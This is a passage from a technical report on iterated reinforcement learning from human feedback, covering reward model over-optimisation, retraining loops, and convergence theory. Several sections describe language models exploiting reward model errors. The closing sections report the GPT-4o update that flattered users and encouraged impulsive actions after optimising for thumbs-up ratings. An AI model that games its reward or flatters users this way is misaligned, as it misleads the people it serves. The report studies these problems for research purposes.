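Here $d$ is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the language model's answers have moved from its initial ones. The numbers $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so the gold score peaked later and higher.

More comparisons also helped. One pass over four times as many comparisons did much better than one pass over the original set, while four passes over the original set did no better than one. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for the number of comparisons, and that the same rise and fall occurs with methods that have no separate reward model.

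Gao and colleagues also calculated what retraining might achieve. Suppose that $k$ rounds each cover an equal part of the distance $d$, and that each new reward model is as reliable around its own starting point as the first one was. The final gold score is then higher by

$$\beta\,d\ln k.$$

At the distance $d$ where a single round's score peaks, that score is exactly $\beta d$, so four rounds would reach $1+\ln4\approx2.4$ times that score. The formula cannot hold as the steps become arbitrarily small, and Gao and colleagues left testing it to later work.

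By then Anthropic was already retraining its reward models regularly. Bai and colleagues used their best language model to collect comparisons, mixed these with all the earlier ones, and trained new reward models and language models on the combined data, which this report calls accumulated retraining. Optimisation makes a model's answers less varied, so they deployed several versions at once to keep the data diverse.

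To check whether the benefit came only from having more data, the researchers trained two 52-billion-parameter models on the same number of comparisons. One used about 44,000 comparisons from the original dataset. The other used about 15,000 from each of three sources: that dataset, answers that a reward model had picked as the best of several, and answers from the retrained models. People clearly preferred the second model. The source of the comparisons therefore mattered, but the experiment did not separate the effect of retraining from the effect of using the picked answers.

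### Four rounds with a simulated judge

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran the loop for four rounds. Their language model had 410 million parameters and their reward models had 70 million or 160 million. In each round, they used a 7-billion-parameter reward model instead of people to compare responses to 1,000 prompts, then optimised the language model for 6,000 steps. They repeated most set-ups eight times with different random seeds and varied three parts of the loop.

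| Part of the loop | Options | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons used for the refit | All rounds, a sample from all rounds, or the newest round | All rounds worked best, and the sample was slightly better than the newest round |
| Reward used for optimisation | Newest reward model, or one of several ways to combine all of them | Similar results with small reward models |
| Where the language model starts each round | Original model, a blend, or the latest model | The original was the most reliable and the latest was the worst |

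Retraining over several rounds improved on a single round for every way of choosing the comparisons. In the first round, the gold score became negative once the KL divergence passed about 200, but by the fourth round it stayed positive beyond that point. Keeping all the comparisons helped most when the divergence was between 50 and 200. The gains became small after three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained in every set-up.

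Pooling probably helped mainly by giving the reward model more data. By round four, the pool held comparisons for 4,000 prompts, while the newest round alone covered 1,000. The sample from all rounds also covered 1,000 prompts, and it beat the newest round only slightly. Gao and colleagues had found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Their set-up was different, but a single round may have been too little data here too.

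Combining old reward models was more useful with the 160-million-parameter reward models. By round four, optimising either the average or the lowest of their scores worked nearly as well as pooling the comparisons. However, this requires every old reward model to score every answer during optimisation.

The starting point also mattered, because a language model that had exploited one reward model's mistakes carried the resulting habits into the next round. When each round started from the latest model, the average gold score never rose above zero in rounds three and four. This set-up is the closest to Gao and colleagues' calculation, which assumes that each round continues from the last. But their calculation splits a fixed distance into short stages, whereas Wolf and colleagues optimised for the full 6,000 steps in every round. Starting each round from the original model instead discards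 earlier progress, which limits how good the final model can become.

Wolf and colleagues point out that the loop is a case of performative prediction, but that the usual convergence theorem does not apply because a small change in the scores can greatly change the best policy. Even if the loop settled on a stable reward model, that model could still underrate answers that the language model never writes.

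### When retraining makes things worse

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, found cases where retraining fails to correct the mistakes that the policy exploits. In one simulation, the policy chose a point in ten-dimensional space, and the true value had a single peak. The reward model was a small neural network trained on a buffer of 50 points, with five new ones each round. The policy first approached the peak and then drifted away. This drift was most likely when the reward model was too small to represent the true value, and a larger one helped considerably.

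The proposed remedy accounts for how the reward model will change when it trains on the policy's answers. If training on an answer would lower its score, the answer is probably overrated, so the method lowers the score in advance. If training would raise the score, the method raises it in advance. In practice, the developer can estimate the correction from the difference between the last two reward models' scores.

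They tested this on Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, for 500 rounds, with another model as the judge. On 817 questions from a truthfulness test, the version that uses only the last two reward models won 242 comparisons with ordinary retraining, lost 201 and tied 374. A version that queried the judge about each candidate answer did better, with 440 wins and 256 losses, but it would require many more labels if the judges were human. Both versions can only choose among eight answers that the language model has already written.

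A retraining loop can also make a model's answers less varied even if the judgements are perfect. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) studies methods that maximise the chance that people prefer the model's answer, minus a penalty for moving away from a *reference model*. Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B, and the reference model gives each answer half the time. With a penalty coefficient of 1/5, one round raises the share of A to 62%. If the reference model stays the same, the share stays at 62% in later rounds. But if the developer makes each new model the next reference, every round multiplies the odds of A by about 1.65. After ten rounds the model gives A 99% of the time, although 40% of people prefer B.

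This may be part of why Wolf and colleagues got poor results when they continued from the latest model. The latest model then also becomes the reference, and the answers did lose variety. Chen, He and colleagues prove that such loops can also oscillate forever if preferences are circular, with most people preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. The loop settles if the updates are gentle enough and enough of the data comes from outside the current model.

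### Why greedy preference learning can succeed

Most of these loops are greedy, meaning they optimise the current reward model without deliberate exploration. Greedy learners often settle on a suboptimal policy, but iterated preference learning works well in practice. Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Online Alignment Methods*, offers an explanation based on the penalty for diverging from the reference model.

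Let $\pi_0$ be the reference model and $1/\eta$ the coefficient of the penalty. The policy that best balances the reward and the penalty gives answer $a$ to prompt $x$ with probability

$$\pi(a\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_0(a\mid x)\,e^{\eta R(x,a)}.$$

It shifts probability toward high-scoring answers but never rules out an answer that the reference model could give. If scores lie between 0 and 1, every answer keeps at least a fraction $e^{-\eta}$ of its probability under the reference model, or about 37% for $\eta=1$ and 5% for $\eta=3$.

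Regret can come from not knowing which answer is best or from the policy's deliberate randomness, and Kang separates the two. Suppose two answers have true rewards of 1 and 0, and the reward model scores them 0.8 and 0. With $\eta=1$ and equal starting probabilities, the policy gives the better answer 69% of the time, compared with 73% if the scores were correct. The usual measure of regret includes this shortfall. Kang's measure excludes it because the reward model already ranks the right answer first, and a developer could use that answer.

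Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, had already proved that the usual regret of a greedy learner grows only logarithmically. Kang proves that regret from ranking the wrong answer first stays below a constant, however long the loop runs. The argument has three steps:

1. Every answer keeps some minimum probability, so comparisons involving it continue to arrive.
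2. A reward model that ranks the wrong answer first must therefore mispredict those comparisons by at least a fixed amount.
3. The chance that such a model still fits the pooled data best falls exponentially with the number of rounds. Adding up these shrinking chances over all rounds gives a finite total.

The policy's randomness removes the decoys that can trap a greedy learner, much as varied situations can. So diverse data can replace deliberate exploration, as long as the learner keeps receiving it.

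### Do the assumptions fit practice?

The theorem requires that some candidate reward model is exactly right, that people choose according to its scores, and that one answer to each prompt is best by a fixed margin. It also requires a fixed reference model that sometimes gives this best answer. The margin condition is hard to meet for most open questions, which have many almost equally good answers, but Kang argues that one can merge answers whose differences people can't perceive. That seems reasonable when the aim is to find a good answer. A reward model too small to represent people's judgements is a more serious problem, as the simulations by Gauthier and colleagues suggest.

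The size of $\eta$ may matter most. For comparisons between two answers, with rewards between −1 and 1, the constant in Kang's bound grows at least in proportion to $e^{8\eta}$. This factor is about 3,000 for $\eta=1$ and 26 billion for $\eta=3$. Bai and colleagues used a penalty coefficient of 0.001, which means $\eta=1{,}000$, and thought they might not need a penalty. Wolf and colleagues used 0.0001, and Gao and colleagues used no penalty in most of their experiments. At such values the guaranteed minimum probability is practically zero. Real training stops long before it reaches the formula's policy, which leaves the language model more random than the formula implies but also means that the theorem doesn't describe it.

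Kang also ran a simulation with only six possible answers, for $\eta$ between 1 and 3. The regret from wrong rankings fell to nearly zero well before round 100, which is far better than the bound guarantees. However, the second answer in each comparison came from the reference model, which was equally likely to choose any of the six. Wu and colleagues' algorithm also takes one answer in every pair from the reference model, which serves as an exploration distribution much like Ross and Bagnell's. Kang's theorem covers the case where both answers come from the current policy, but the simulation does not test that case.

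### The cost of staying near the reference model

The penalty is useful because a reward model is most reliable for answers like those in its training data. But the penalty also limits how much the language model can improve. Suppose the reference model gives the best answer once in 1,000 attempts, and this answer deserves a score of 1 while all others deserve 0.

| $\eta$ | Chance of the best answer with correct scores | Chance of the best answer with scores reversed |
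|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | 1 in 2,700 |
| 3 | 2% | 1 in 20,000 |
| 7 | 52% | 1 in 1.1 million |
| 10 | 96% | 1 in 22 million |

With a strong penalty (small $\eta$), the language model hardly uses what it has learned. A weak penalty lets it make good use of correct scores, but if the reward model underrates the best answer, that answer almost disappears from the data. A developer can reduce this trade-off by collecting comparisons with a random policy and then giving users the answer that the reward model ranks first, which is the use Kang intends.

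The penalty also didn't make optimisation safer at a given distance in Gao and colleagues' experiments. The gold score depended only on how far the language model had moved from its starting point, so the penalty worked like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

### Adding a bonus for uncertain answers

Another way to find underrated answers is optimism, which means adding a bonus to the scores of answers on which there is little data. In the three-answer example, a bonus of 4 would raise the score of the admission of uncertainty from 2 to 6, above the short guess at 5. The language model would then write some admissions of uncertainty, people would compare them with other answers, and the reward model would learn their true value. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) argues for such methods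 on the grounds that ordinary sampling is inefficient because it relies entirely on the language model's own randomness.

However, bonuses may bring little benefit, and calculating how uncertain a large reward model is can take a lot of computation. In Wu and colleagues' simulations, greedy sampling did about as well as the more elaborate methods. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, add that each round improves the data for the next one. If the first batch of comparisons is large enough to reveal something about good answers, the new model writes better answers, and comparisons between those are more informative.

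This reply is convincing when good answers are close to what the model already writes, but weaker when the best answer is rare and the reward model has underrated it. Even a bonus may not be enough if the penalty stays in place. In the table's example with $\eta=3$ and reversed scores, a bonus of 1 raises the chance of the best answer from 1 in 20,000 to only 1 in 1,000, the same as under the reference model. A stronger model or a human expert could write such answers directly and add them to the comparisons.

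### Learning from users' reactions

Developers can also learn from ordinary users' reactions, which are plentiful and come from real use. OpenAI tried this in an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, which it finished releasing on 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later.

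OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal. This was one of several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It also believes the user ratings probably made the problem worse, because they can favour agreeable answers. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI did not say how much of the effect came from the ratings.

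The usual checks did not stop the release. The automated evaluations looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery and decided to trust the users. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A short trial has a similar weakness to ordinary regret, because it can't show how months of using the new model would affect people.

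### When the judgements themselves are wrong

More comparisons help when the reward model has too little data, and new ones help when it scores the language model's current answers too highly. Neither helps if people reliably prefer the worse answer. Suppose 60% of raters prefer a flattering answer to a more accurate one. With 100 comparisons, there is about a 2% chance that most favour the accurate answer. With 10,000, the chance is practically zero, so extra data only makes the reward model more likely to learn the wrong ranking. Exploration doesn't help either, since raters would judge the newly found answers by the same standard.

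Gao and colleagues distinguish this from the over-optimisation they measured. Like Wolf and colleagues, they treat the simulated judge as correct by definition. When over-optimisation shrinks from round to round in such an experiment, the reward model is getting closer to the simulated judge, but not necessarily to what people need, because real people may misjudge that.

A developer needs information from outside the judgements to correct mistakes in them. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI began adding tests for flattery to its release process and committed to blocking a release over problems with a model's behaviour, even if users in a trial like the model. It also planned to give expert testers' impressions more weight. OpenAI still expects its tests to miss some subtle problems, which it would discover only after release.
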